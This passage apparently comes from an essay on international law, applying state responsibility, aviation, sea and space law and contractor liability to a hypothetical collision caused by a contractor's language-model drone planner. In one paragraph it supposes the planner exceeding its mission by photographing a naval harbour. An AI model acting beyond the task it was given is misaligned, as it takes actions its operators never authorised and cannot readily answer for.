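Suppose B has complete records of the collision between its helicopter and drone 20, and they show that C's planner sent the order. The law of state responsibility determines whether State A is legally responsible for that order. The main text is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. International courts treat many of them as binding customary law, although they are not a treaty.

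A is responsible for the conduct of its own coastguard, which is an organ of the state. If A's law empowers C, a private company, to exercise governmental authority, such as directing rescue traffic, A is also responsible for what C does in that role, even when C exceeds its instructions. If C has only an ordinary service contract, B can hold A responsible only by showing that C acted on A's instructions or under A's direction or control.

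The second test is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that this did not make it responsible for their violations of the laws of war. Responsibility would have required effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. By analogy, paying for C's planner would not be enough to make A responsible for each order the planner gives.

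A's signed grant to C would be good evidence of an instruction. If the planner went beyond the grant, B would ask, following the commission's commentary, whether the act was incidental to the mission or clearly outside it. Sending a drone to the wrong part of the search area looks incidental, but A could plausibly disown photographing a naval harbour for smugglers because that does not look incidental.

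The articles were written for people and organisations and do not mention software that chooses its own actions. On the simplest reading, the planner is C's tool and its orders count as C's conduct. That reading is harder to defend if a fourth party, State D, planted the forged bulletin that misled the planner. D may then be responsible for the attack, but A may also have failed to take reasonable care. Under the articles, several states can be responsible for the same harm, although the victim cannot recover more than its loss.

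Even if the order counts as A's conduct, A is responsible only if the order broke an international obligation, and an honest accident may not break one. A and B can cover such accidents by agreeing that each will pay for damage its agents cause, whether or not anyone was at fault. Space law already has such a rule. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object pays for damage the object does on the ground, even if a private company built it. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

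B's failure to send drone 20 the new policy would reduce its claim, because the articles take the injured state's negligence into account. Refusing to open sealed records could also count against a state. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed the United Kingdom to rely more heavily on inference because the evidence was in territory Albania controlled. But the court can hear such a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction.

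### The nationality of a machine

Ships and aircraft have a nationality, so other states know whose rules apply to them and whom to approach after an accident. An aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it, and only one state may register it at a time. Drone 20 therefore remains B's aircraft while C's planner directs it, but its registration does not show who is giving it orders.

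A's uncrewed boats fit the rules less well. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and its crew, and an uncrewed boat has neither aboard. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The United States said the drone was its property and immune from seizure, while China called it an unidentified device that might endanger shipping. China returned it five days later, but the two countries did not settle the legal question. A signed identity would have made it harder for China to call the drone unidentified, but would not have decided whether the drone had a warship's immunity.

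No register records the nationality of software. A fleet operator may be registered in one state and run its planner on servers in another, using a model trained in a third. Each state could claim that its rules apply, or that the planner is another state's responsibility. The Chinese and Estonian codes link an agent to an owner but do not give it a nationality.

A and B can settle this between themselves by agreeing that the state named in an agent's certificate is legally responsible for that agent. A would then be responsible for planner 4 wherever the servers were. The agreement would bind only A and B, so the fisherman's lawyer would still have to argue about which courts can hear the claim.

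### Passing the bill along

States usually try to pass such liability on to their contractors. Suppose the collision costs B $12 million, and arbitrators put half of it down to B's failure to update the drone. A owes B $6 million. Its contract obliges C to repay all of this, but C has $4 million of insurance and $1 million of its own to spare. C's contract with the company that supplied its language model caps that company's liability at one year's fees, $200,000. A is left with

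$6 million − ($4 million + $1 million + $0.2 million) = $0.8 million

A cannot use its contract with C to justify paying B less, because B never agreed to that contract. A should therefore check C's insurance before the search and require C to bind its subcontractors to the same duties to keep logs, admit the investigator and carry insurance.

Since 1988, American military contractors have had a defence against liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The defence suits a propeller better than a planner based on a language model, because nobody can specify in advance how the planner will interpret each weather bulletin.

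States sometimes share the cost of damage by a fixed formula. When one NATO member's forces damage a third party's property while on duty in another member state, the visiting state normally pays 75 per cent and the host 25, provided the visitor alone was responsible. The third party claims from the host, so it does not have to sue a foreign government. A and B could adopt the same arrangement for the fisherman's claim.

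The partners in the International Space Station went further and waived most claims against each other and each other's contractors, with exceptions such as wilful misconduct. A similar waiver would let C join the search without fear of a ruinous bill, and would make witnesses more candid with B's investigators. It would also remove much of C's financial reason to buy the $100,000 safeguard, so A and B would have to require it for entry and have the auditor check it.
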